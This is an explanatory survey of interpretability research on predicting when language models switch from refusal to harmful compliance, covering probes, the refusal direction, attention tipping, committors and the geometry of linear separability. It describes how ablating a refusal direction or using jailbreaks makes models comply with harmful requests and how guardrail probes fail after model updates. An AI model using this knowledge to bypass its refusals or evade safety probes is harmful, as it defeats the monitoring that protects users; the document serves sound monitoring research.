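# Behaviour switches with several routes: when one number cannot summarise a language model's internal state

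## What are a behaviour switch, a coordinate and a route?

A behaviour switch is a change in a language model's output from one kind to another, such as from refusing a request to complying with it. Rewording the prompt can cause a switch, as can altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. A switch can also happen by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The outcome is the behaviour in which the generation ends. Developers would like to predict some switches, especially from refusal to harmful compliance. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate a single number from the model's internal state and monitor whether it passes a limit. How reliable that number is depends partly on whether the model has one internal way of switching or several.

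### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. Part of the addition comes from attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens using weights the model computes from the current text. The rest comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks the most likely token ("greedy decoding") or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

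An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each of its activations holds 2,304 numbers. A trajectory is the sequence of activations, or of tokens, leading to an outcome. Even a short answer produces thousands of activations.

Researchers often look at only one of them, the activation at the last token of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models respond when a prompt puts values in conflict, used this activation to predict which kind of response would follow. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this activation depends only on the prompt and is computed before the model writes anything.

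### Directions, probes and interventions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful one gives (3, 0), a direction that points from harmless to harmful. Scaled to length one, it becomes (1, 0). Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, the activation's score. An activation of (2.5, 7) scores 2.5, because the 7 is multiplied by 0.

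Activations in real models have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. The direction is the difference between two mean activations, and projecting an activation onto it gives a linear coordinate. More generally, a coordinate is any single number computed from the internal state to track a switch.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property or an outcome, such as whether the model is about to refuse. The simplest kind is again a direction, which training picks because it separates labelled examples well. Probes take little extra compute to run, since the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of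 its Gemini model.

A probe's score can also easily mislead. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, so it could fit its training data perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. The study therefore scored it only on examples outside its training set, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure the scores expected by chance.

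To act on a probe's score, someone has to choose a decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the system flags a prompt that scores 0.9 and passes one that scores 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, so 10 flags on 1,000 harmless prompts is a rate of 1%. AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's performance, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 for their best probes of truthfulness and sentiment, which means that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it 96 to 98 times in 100.

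A probe with a high AUROC can still flag too many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

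Probing only reads activations. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. For example, adding a "positive sentiment" direction can make the model's next words more cheerful. Ablation removes the component along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy example, ablating (1, 0) turns (2.5, 7) into (0, 7).

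### One direction for refusal

Chat models get extra training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway, for example by wrapping the request in a story or adding apparent gibberish found by an automated search.

The best-known case for a one-number account of this switch is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. At many layers and token positions, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets as a candidate direction. For each model they kept the candidate that worked best in trial interventions. Ablating that direction throughout the model made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless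 requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. They also found that a gibberish suffix lowered the activations' component along the same direction in one small model.

This result is neat but easy to overinterpret. Arditi and colleagues called it an "existence proof". They used rules of thumb to select the direction and did not know what it represents. It could be harm, refusal, or something that usually accompanies both. Finding one direction that works also doesn't rule out others, and later studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found more.

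### A tipping boundary from attention

The second case starts from theory. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, asked why a model can begin an answer well and then become false or harmful, even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), they traced this change to competition inside a single attention head, the basic unit of the attention operation. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), they expressed this explanation as a formula and tested it.

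The account needs three vectors. **A** stands for the prompt ("Is the Earth flat?"), **B** for desirable answers ("The Earth is round") and **D** for undesirable ones ("The Earth is flat"). In real models they obtain **B** and **D** by averaging activations over six sample phrases each. If **r** is the model's current state, the coordinate is

x = **r** · (**D** − **B**).

The next piece of output resembles **B** when x is negative and **D** when x is positive. The tipping boundary is x = 0.

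The state **r** is an average of what the text already contains, weighted by attention. At the start the text is only the prompt, so **r** = **A**. Suppose the prompt lies on the good side and the model produces a **B**. That **B** joins the text and moves the average from **A** towards **B**. This move can be unsafe. If **B** · **D** is larger than **B** · **B**, which can happen when **D** is longer than **B** and points in roughly the same direction, then every good sentence pushes x up.

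The vectors that Johnson and Huo use for illustration, **A** = (0.4, −0.3), **B** = (0.8, 0) and **D** = (0.9, 0.5), make this concrete. The prompt alone gives x = −0.11, so a **B** comes out. A pure **B** state would give +0.08. After one **B**, attention puts a weight of about 0.42 on the prompt and 0.58 on the **B**, and x comes to almost exactly zero. A second **B** would carry it to about +0.03, well over the boundary. For a single head, the number of good outputs before the first bad one is roughly

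n\* ≈ [**A** · (**B** − **D**)] / [**B** · (**D** − **B**)] × exp[**B** · (**A** − **B**)].

The numerator is how strongly the prompt favours the good side, the denominator is how strongly each **B** favours the bad side, and the exponential is the attention the prompt gets relative to one **B**.

In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the derivation to any number of layers, for a simplified model that keeps attention but omits most other components. The boundary stays at x = 0, but tipping happens later in deeper models because each layer mixes some of the prompt back in.

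With no fitted parameters, the rule correctly sorted 19 of 21 cases into immediate or delayed tipping, across three loaded prompts and seven models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters. This is a good result for such a simple theory, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the "observed" tipping point is the step at which the same kind of dot product first favours **D**. The test therefore largely measures whether the formula can predict its own coordinate. The earlier paper includes a more independent check, based on what the sentences mean. In six of the smaller models, the activations and the sentences agreed in 16 of 18 cases on whether undesirable output appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, since "The Earth is not flat" lies close to "The Earth is flat" in activation space. The formula also predicted the timing correctly in 16 of 18 cases there, compared with 13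 for a rule that always predicts immediate tipping.

The seven models are also just text predictors without safety training, so none of this tests the switch from refusal to compliance. Huo and Johnson say that their mechanism does not cover every failure.

The two cases use different numbers. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, followed x through the layers of the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. On the flat-Earth prompt, x started near zero, dipped slightly to the good side and then grew to 405 times its early size. They compared its axis, **D** − **B**, with a refusal direction built following Arditi and colleagues. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.04 on a factual control question and 0.38 to 0.65 on the three loaded topics. The two directions partly overlap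 on those topics but are still clearly different.

### What counts as a route

Both coordinates measure how far a switch has progressed, but not which route it took. Chemical physicists face the same problem with molecules that can change between two stable shapes along several paths. They call a number that tracks this change a reaction coordinate. Their ideal reaction coordinate is the committor, which is the probability that a process will reach one outcome before the other, given its present state.

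A route, in a language model, is a group of trajectories that reach the same outcome through similar internal states, distinct from those of other groups. Routes are defined by what happens inside the model, not by what the attacker typed. *Minionese* reports a 2025 finding that models seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and may still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. So one can imagine two routes to compliance. The harm signal could stay high while the refusal signal drops, or the harm signal could never rise, leaving nothing to trigger a refusal.

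A role-play attack and a gibberish suffix share a route if both leave the harm signal high but disable refusal. A single attack can also have two routes. Translation into a rare language, for example, might hide the harm in some requests and only weaken refusal in others. Even two random samples from the same prompt could take different routes. A list of jailbreak types is therefore a list of attacks to try, and the number of entries need not equal the number of routes.

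The definition depends on what counts as "similar". Researchers must choose which layers and tokens to compare, how to measure distance, and how large a gap makes two groups distinct. Different choices can give different counts, so saying that a model has three routes means little without specifying those choices. Counting directions (vectors) instead does not solve the problem, because trajectories from two routes may move along the same direction and trajectories on a single route may move along several.

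### Three jobs for one number

People try to use a coordinate for at least three things: predicting the outcome, controlling it, and explaining how it came about. If a coordinate works for one of these, that is only weak evidence that it will work for another.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), which worked mainly with Gemma 2-2B, shows most clearly that a direction can detect a property without giving control over the related behaviour. For output format, one direction does both. It separates answers in which the model wraps its data in code-block markers from answers in which it does not, and adding it removed the markers from every test query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. By contrast, when asked for the capital of the invented country "Norlandia", the model often makes one up, although a probe on its activations separates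 invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Adding the difference-in-means direction for "invented" made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A direction that does produce refusals is nearly perpendicular to that one. Galeone and colleagues tested whether this angle predicts which detectors can also steer, and found that it does not.

The gap between how well a direction detects a concept and how well it steers the model also varies with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions between a good separator of two classes and the plain difference in means, and compared how strongly they steered at equal side effects on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, even though the difference in means was the poorer probe. For sentiment, the two steered about equally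 well. A gap arises because a good detector gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, and uses anything that correlates with the label, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces this concern back to 2019, when researchers pointed out that a probe's accuracy may reflect the power of the probe itself.

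Explaining how a switch came about is a different task from forecasting or controlling it. In the example of the two imagined routes into compliance, a coordinate could forecast compliance perfectly while taking the same value on both routes, and a strong enough push towards refusal could block both. Neither result would show whether the model had registered the harm. To show that, the coordinate has to differ between the routes even though both end in compliance, so a coordinate that does this well may be useless for forecasting compliance.

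These roles are easy to confuse in the case of the refusal direction. Ablating it makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. But a user's jailbreak may produce compliance in a different way. Checking this requires examining the activations under the jailbreak itself, which the 2024 paper did for one kind of attack in one small model.

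## Do several routes rule out every one-number summary?

Several routes do not rule out every one-number summary, at least when there are only two outcomes. The committor, which is the probability of reaching one outcome before the other, contains all the information in the present state about which outcome will follow, however many routes lead there. But it can take the same value on every route, so it can forecast a switch without showing how the switch is happening. Measuring it for a language model also takes a lot of computation.

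*Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (Ma and Li, 2024) traces the idea to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on how ions recombine. Around 2000, chemical physicists adopted it as the standard for judging reaction coordinates.

### One value for each state

Imagine a process that hops at random between states until it reaches outcome A or outcome B. The chance of each hop depends only on the present state, an assumption called the Markov property. Let q(s) be the committor of state s, counted as the chance of reaching B first, so that q is 0 at A and 1 at B. For every other state,

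q(s) = Σ p(s → s′) q(s′),

where p(s → s′) is the probability of hopping from s to s′ and the sum runs over all the states that can come next. Each state's value is therefore the average of its successors' values, weighted by how likely each successor is. A state that leads half the time to a value of 0.9 and half the time to a value of 0.1 has a committor of 0.5.

This definition applies however many routes there are. It gives one equation for each state, and if the process is certain to reach A or B eventually, a finite set of such equations has exactly one solution. A new route adds states and equations, but every state still has a single value.

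A small example has two mirrored routes from a start to an end, each with an early and a late state. From an early state, the process moves on to the late state of the same route with probability 0.5 and returns to the start with probability 0.5. From a late state, it reaches the end with probability 0.8 and falls back to the early state with probability 0.2. If the start counts as outcome A and the end as outcome B, the equations for either route are

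q(early) = 0.5 × q(late) + 0.5 × 0

q(late) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × q(early).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q(early) = 0.4 + 0.1 × q(early), so q(early) is 0.444 and q(late) is 0.889. Both routes have the same two values. An observer who sees 0.889 knows that the process will reach the end about eight times in nine, and learning the route would not improve that forecast. But the observer can't work out the route from the number.

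Other coordinates do worse. Suppose the start has the activation (0, 0), the two states of route 1 have (1, 0) and (2, 0), and those of route 2 have (0, 1) and (0, 2). A coordinate that reads only the first entry works well on route 1. On route 2 it stays at 0, so it gives the late state, which has an 89% chance of reaching the end, the same value as the start. One number is still enough to recover the committor here, because the sum of the two entries is 1 in both early states and 2 in both late states. In other layouts no linear coordinate can do this, as the next section shows.

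The committor cannot distinguish the routes here because they are exact mirror images. If the late state of route 2 reached the end with probability 0.5 and fell back with probability 0.5, the values on that route would be 0.333 and 0.667. All four states would then have different values, so the committor would happen to identify the route. This is not reliable in a system with millions of states, because many of them will have almost the same value.

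### Recovering the routes

A single committor value may not show the route, but the committor values of all states, together with the probabilities of moving between states, are enough to identify it. Transition path theory uses them to study the stretches of a trajectory that leave A and reach B without returning to A in between. For each state, the theory multiplies three quantities: how often the process visits the state, the probability that it will reach B next, and the probability that it came from A most recently. The product is the probability of finding the process in that state during a successful transition.

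The theory also gives the flow of successful transitions between states, called the reactive current. *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021) describes this current as revealing the mechanism of a transition. In the mirrored example, if the process leaves the start by each route equally often, each route carries half of the current.

Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, showed how to see several routes when there are too many variables to draw a map. Their simplest example is a particle that heat pushes around on an energy landscape with two deep wells. The particle can cross between the wells directly over a single ridge or detour through a shallow third well. They solved the committor equation on a 200 by 200 grid and chose a temperature at which both routes contributed meaningfully.

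They then grouped the positions visited during successful crossings by committor value and plotted the distribution of each position variable within each group. The distributions split into two branches. At the same committor value, the vertical position y was near zero on the direct route, while on the detour it rose towards the shallow well at about 1.5. An average would have hidden this split, because it falls between the branches, where few particles go.

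Their second example, a genetic switch with seven chemical species and about 2.8 million states, shows that an obvious marker of progress can mislead. Two proteins, A and B, compete to control a piece of DNA, and pairs of either protein can bind to it. Strand and colleagues found a committor of only about 0.35 when the DNA was as likely to hold a B pair as an A pair, which might seem to be the halfway point of the switch from A to B. The committor is below one half because the cell also needs a stock of B pairs to keep the DNA from switching back.

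Finding routes this way does not always require solving the equations for every state. *Following the Committor Flow* (2025) alternated between learning an approximate committor and sampling along the paths it implied. This method recovered both pathways in a landscape with three wells.

### What counts as the state of a language model

For a language model, the full sequence of tokens so far is a complete state. With fixed weights and sampling settings, it determines the probability of every next token, and so of every possible continuation. If A is refusal and B is compliance, the committor equation becomes

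q(text) = Σ p(token | text) × q(text + token).

Unlike the molecules, a language model can never return to an earlier state while it generates text, because the text only grows. If the model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies, the committor is already between 0 and 1 before the reply begins.

A single activation may not capture a model's complete state. The last-layer activation at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token, but later tokens also depend on what attention retrieves from earlier positions. Two texts could therefore produce the same activation at one layer but differ in how likely the model is to comply. This matters especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal in one such model depends jointly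 on its activations and the reasoning it has already written.

The equation can also help show that a probe is not measuring the committor. If the next token is certain, the sum has only one term, so the committor cannot change. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) followed a refusal probe through the reasoning of models that eventually complied with harmful requests. The score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Those tokens are mostly fixed formatting, so the committor can change very little there. The probe may have measured something real, such as whether the model had recognised the harm, but its sudden drop cannot reflect an equally sudden drop in the chance of refusal.

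Chemical physicists test for this kind of mistake directly by collecting many states that share the value of a proposed coordinate that should mark the halfway point, then estimating the committor of each. The estimates cluster around 0.5 if the coordinate is good, and spread out or pile up near 0 and 1 if it is bad. As Ma and Li point out, the average can't distinguish these cases, since equal numbers of zeros and ones also average 0.5.

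Two angles define the stable shapes of alanine dipeptide, a small and well-studied molecule, but only one of them helps determine the committor, the probability that the molecule will reach one shape before the other. The committor also depends on a third angle that few people would have guessed. A probe that separates finished refusals from finished compliance could likewise fail to predict how an unfinished text will end. Researchers could check by continuing many texts with the same score and comparing how often each ends in refusal.

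### Estimating outcomes by resampling

The most direct way to estimate a committor is to stop a generation partway, let the model continue many times and count the outcomes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this with final answers as the outcomes. It took one generated text, tried the likely alternatives at each token, sampled continuations from each and used another language model to extract the answers. This gave the probability of every answer at every point in the text. Sometimes a single token changed these probabilities sharply.

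It is hard to tell such a jump from noise with few samples, so Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took many more in *Forking Fast*. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two models of 8 billion parameters and sampled 200 continuations for each likely token, at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other. For two questions they sampled 1,000. With this much data, most of the jaggedness disappeared, and the curves were flat or drifted slowly apart from a few sharp changes. So only a handful of tokens in these answers did much to change the outcome.

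Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied resampling to refusal. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. An automated grader scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation of the scores within a chain was only 0.003. This model's written reasoning had almost always determined whether it would refuse before it started its answer.

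To find out when that happened, they chose 32 prompts per model on which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, and sampled ten continuations after each sentence. The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence in a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

The wording of the first sentence of the reasoning could greatly affect whether the model complied. On a request about identity theft, the Llama model averaged 0.98 for compliance when its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. Each average comes from 15 continuations. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected prompts on which the reasoning decided the outcome. On many other prompts the models refused every time, so there was no switch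 to locate.

Uncertainty about the next token also differs from uncertainty about the outcome. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines how a model with 32 billion parameters solved one geometry problem. At each of 128 line breaks in the reasoning, the paper estimates the chance of a correct answer from 16 continuations. The estimate moved between 0.62 and 1.00 in roughly the first quarter of the text, where the model repeatedly made and repaired mistakes, and then stayed at 1. But six of the ten places chosen for their high uncertainty about the next token were in that later part, where the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

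Sixteen successes out of 16 at a single line break don't prove that the outcome was certain, because a true success rate of 0.83 would produce the same result about one time in 20. The long run of line breaks with this result is much better evidence than any one of them.

### Commitment curves and forced answers

A method that takes less compute is to cut off the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for three models on four sets of reasoning problems, and recorded each model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually jumped in a single step. In 3,119 reasoning chains from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The paper calls the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. A Gemma model reached it after 13% to 23% of its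 reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

They also altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B to see which parts mattered. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the final answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. This supports the claim that the later text usually has little effect on the answer, even when it contains phrases that look like careful rechecking. The transition looks abrupt partly because they kept only chains in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence.

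These curves are related to the committor, which is the probability that the model will reach a given answer if it carries on. But the curves are based on forced answers, which show what the model would answer if it had to stop now. On a long multiplication, a model might have almost no chance of giving the right product immediately but a 95% chance of reaching it after ten more lines. The forced-answer curve would start near 0 and jump late, while the committor would be 0.95 all along. A late jump therefore does not show that the outcome was undecided until then.

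Forced answers can still give information about the route. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 50 school maths problems, once without a hint and once with the correct answer as a hint. Every 30 tokens, they forced five answers and counted how many matched the model's eventual one. Without the hint, the model typically completed 73% of its reasoning before at least four of the five matched, compared with 3% with the hint.

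This timing separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 on the 40 problems where both runs were correct. The history of the curve can therefore show how a run reached its answer, even when two runs end with the same answer and the same certainty. However, the test was easy because the two groups had different prompts by design, and the hint stayed in the prompt during the forced answers, so the model could copy it. The experiment did not test the harder case of separating two internal routes that start from the same prompt.

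### Reading the probabilities from activations

If activations contain the outcome probabilities, a probe could avoid most of the computation that resampling requires. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and ten maths word problems. They estimated the probability of each answer at each token by resampling, then trained a linear probe to predict all of these probabilities from the activation at that token.

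Zur and colleagues scored the probe by its KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 being a perfect match. The probe scored 0.11 at its best reported layer, while always betting on the most common answer scored 0.85. A probe on activations from a Gemma model that had read the same text scored 0.19. The text alone therefore reveals a good deal about the likely answer, and the model's own activations contain somewhat more information. But they held out token positions for testing, not whole problems, and neighbouring positions often have nearly the same outcome probabilities. The result is promising evidence that the activations contain this information, but weaker evidence that a probe could find it in unfamiliar problems.

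They also found that steering depends on how settled the outcome is. In one example, pushing the activations towards a different answer worked fairly often until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it almost never did. Across token positions, success at steering towards an answer correlated with the chance of that answer without steering (0.57, with both on logarithmic scales). So a steering attempt may fail only because it came too late.

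Some of the information is available before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning and could often predict the answer. *No Answer Needed* used a single direction to predict whether an answer would be correct, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A direction trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions. These probes are close to committor estimates at the end of the prompt. To be good estimates, though, their scores would have to match actual frequencies, not just rank likely successes above likely failures.

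### When one probability is not enough

The argument for a single number holds only when there are two outcomes, but a model that can refuse or comply might also give an evasive answer. Suppose one text has a 50% chance of refusal and a 50% chance of compliance, while another has a 50% chance of refusal and a 50% chance of evasion. The probability of refusal is the same, but a developer worried about harm would treat the two texts differently.

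With K outcomes there are K probabilities, and because they add up to 1, the last follows from the others. Louwerse and Sivak (2023), in *Information thermodynamics of transition paths between multiple mesostates*, accordingly replace the committor with a list of probabilities and conclude that K outcomes need at least K − 1 numbers. For any two outcomes i and j, they also define a pairwise committor,

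r = q_j / (q_i + q_j).

The pairwise committor from i to j is the chance that the process reaches j first, given that it reaches either i or j before any other outcome. If the chance of being reached first is 0.1 for refusal, 0.3 for compliance and 0.6 for evasion, the pairwise committor from refusal to compliance is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

K − 1 is the most numbers that could be needed, and sometimes fewer are enough. If increasing suspicion moved a model steadily from complying to hedging to refusing, one measure of suspicion might determine all three probabilities. In *Transition manifolds of complex metastable systems*, Bittracher, Koltai and colleagues (2017) give a theoretical reason to expect fewer numbers to be enough. In the molecular systems they studied, the slow changes often follow a few narrow pathways, and the number of coordinates needed to describe them can be smaller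 than the number of slow processes. A developer who cares only about harmful compliance can also merge all the other outcomes into one, which reduces the problem to a single committor.

The committor also depends on whether decoding is random. Under greedy decoding, each text has only one continuation, so its committor is exactly 0 or 1. In Johnson and Huo's greedy-decoding experiments, the outcome was therefore fixed from the first token, even though their coordinate moved gradually towards the boundary. Similarly, Louwerse and Sivak (2021), in *Information Thermodynamics of the Transition-Path Ensemble*, note that in classical mechanics, complete knowledge of a molecule and its surroundings would make the outcome certain. The intermediate probabilities come from not knowing the surroundings. In a language model, they come from not knowing the random numbers used for sampling.

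An observer can still get probabilities between 0 and 1 under greedy decoding by looking at less than the full text. For instance, the model might comply with 40% of all prompts that have a probe score of 0.7. But that figure depends on which prompts people send, so it could change quickly if a new jailbreak became popular.

### The cost of an estimate

Even with two outcomes and random sampling, good estimates need many continuations. If the true probability is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.16 with ten samples, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,500. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as Bigelow and colleagues confirmed in their data. Their main experiment used 1.77 billion tokens, or almost 9 million per question for each model. Rare outcomes need even more samples. If a text leads to harmful compliance once in 10,000 continuations, 100 samples will almost always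 contain none. Methods for sampling rare events, covered in a later section, use the probability that a partial text will lead to the outcome to decide which texts to continue.

Chemists face similar computational demands, and typically run 50 to 100 simulations from each state. They can reduce the computation by spreading the runs over many states and fitting a smooth function to the results. *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* (2021) trained a neural network using only the outcome each run had reached, and gave a version for more than two outcomes. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, review related networks, trained on committor values that researchers had estimated beforehand. A probe trained to predict from activations whether sampled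 answers complied works in much the same way. It can approximate the committor with little computation, provided that the activation contains the necessary information and the training data cover the relevant routes.

For curves along a text, Bigelow and colleagues relied on most tokens changing the curve little. They looked for sudden jumps and pooled samples from neighbouring positions between them. Combined with sampling at fewer positions, this reduced the sampling needed to about an eighth, with only a small increase in error. At the largest jumps, where reducing the sampling would help most, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts.

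### Is the committor the ideal coordinate?

McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, disagree with the many chemical physicists who call the committor the perfect reaction coordinate. They object that someone must choose two end states before the committor can be defined. For a folding protein, researchers can defensibly define "folded" and "unfolded" in several ways, and each gives a slightly different committor. Many proteins also have more than two stable states. McGibbon and colleagues prefer a coordinate that depends only on how the system moves and that helps researchers discover the stable states. They propose the single quantity that best predicts the system's future as a whole, which follows the system's slowest process of change.

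Supporters can reply that the committor completely answers a narrower question, namely which of two chosen end states comes next. Louwerse and Sivak proved that it keeps all the information the present state contains about this. *Data-driven Computation of Molecular Reaction Coordinates* (2017) started from a more general criterion and found that the committor satisfies it wherever a committor can be defined. McGibbon and colleagues themselves expected the two coordinates to be nearly equivalent when both end states are known and stable, though they had no proof.

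The objection has less force for behaviour switches than for proteins, because a developer who wants to predict harmful compliance has already chosen the outcome that matters, and every generation reaches an end that can be graded. The developer still has to define that outcome carefully. An answer can refuse in its first sentence and give half of the instructions in the next, and two graders who treat such answers differently will obtain different committors from the same model.

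Another objection is that the committor explains too little. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) acknowledges that it is often considered perfect, but notes that it gives no direct physical insight into the mechanism. The proof by Louwerse and Sivak doesn't answer this objection, because the committor can keep all the information about the outcome and still lose all the information about the route. Strand and colleagues warn that an explanation in terms of the committor alone amounts to "the reaction proceeds because the reaction proceeds". They suggest using it to measure progress while also following quantities with a clear physical meaning. In a language model, that would mean comparing texts that are equally likely to end in compliance and checking whether, for example, the model's representation of harm is strong in some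 and weak in others.

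## When does a single direction fail to separate the outcomes?

A single direction fails to separate the outcomes when the activations that lead to one outcome lie on both sides of those that lead to the other. Suppose one route to compliance shifts activations to the left of the refusals and another shifts them to the right. Then no direction with a single threshold can put all the refusals on one side and all the compliance on the other, though a nonlinear coordinate sometimes can.

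### The convex hull criterion

We can picture each activation as a pin on a board, red if the model refused and blue if it complied. A rubber band stretched around all the red pins encloses their convex hull, and another around all the blue pins encloses theirs. Each hull includes its edge and contains every weighted average of its pins' positions, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The description in terms of averages also works in thousands of dimensions.

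For a finite set of activations, a direction with one threshold separates the two groups if and only if their convex hulls do not intersect.

If the hull of the refusals and the hull of the compliant activations share a point, no direction can separate the two groups, because projection preserves weighted averages. For example, if a point is 30% of one activation and 70% of another, its score is 30% of the first activation's score plus 70% of the second's. Suppose some direction gave every refusal a score below 2 and every compliant activation a score above 2. The shared point is an average of refusals and also an average of compliant activations, so its score would have to be both below 2 and above 2, which is impossible. *The Cumulative Distribution Transform and Linear Pattern Classification* (2015) uses the same argument.

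If the hulls do not meet, the line segment joining their closest points, one in each hull, gives a direction that separates the groups. The plane that cuts this segment in half at right angles has one group on each side. If a refusal lay on or beyond that plane, moving from the red end of the segment towards that refusal would give a point still in the red hull but closer to the blue end, which contradicts the choice of the closest pair. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) gives this proof. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* explains that finding the widest gap between two separable groups is equivalent to finding the closest points of their hulls, so the segment's length also shows how much room there is for error.

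### Two routes in two dimensions

Suppose the refusals fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Two equally common routes lead to compliance, and each takes the activation to a point 4 units from the origin. The convex hull of the compliant activations is the line segment between these two points, so a single direction can separate compliance from refusal only if that segment doesn't touch the disc.

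If both routes move activations the same way, to (4, 0), the line shrinks to a point. Along the direction (1, 0), refusals score between −1 and 1 and compliance scores 4, leaving a gap of 3. The routes may still differ at another layer, but one direction is enough to separate the outcomes.

If the routes are at right angles, they end at (4, 0) and (0, 4). The best direction points midway between them and gives both routes a score of 2.83. Refusals still score at most 1, so the gap narrows to 1.83. Separation is still possible, but noise can more easily cause errors. Adding more routes at right angles narrows the gap further, and a later section covers the effect on detection rates.

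If the routes are opposite, they end at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the line between them passes through the refusals, so no direction can separate the groups. The usual method of subtracting one group's mean from the other's doesn't produce a direction, because the two displacements average to (0, 0). In this symmetric example, every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as if the activations contained no information about the outcome.

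A single direction can fail to separate the outcomes even when the routes aren't exactly opposite. If the angle between them is θ, the gap is 4 cos(θ/2) − 1, which reaches zero at about 151°. If the refusals were more scattered and filled a disc of radius 2, separation would fail at 120°.

Averages can also hide a failure when one route is more common. If three quarters of the compliance in the opposite arrangement took the route to (4, 0), the difference in means would be (2, 0). This direction would rank all compliance by that route above every refusal, and all compliance by the other route below every refusal. Its AUROC would be 0.75, which could be mistaken for mediocre detection of both routes.

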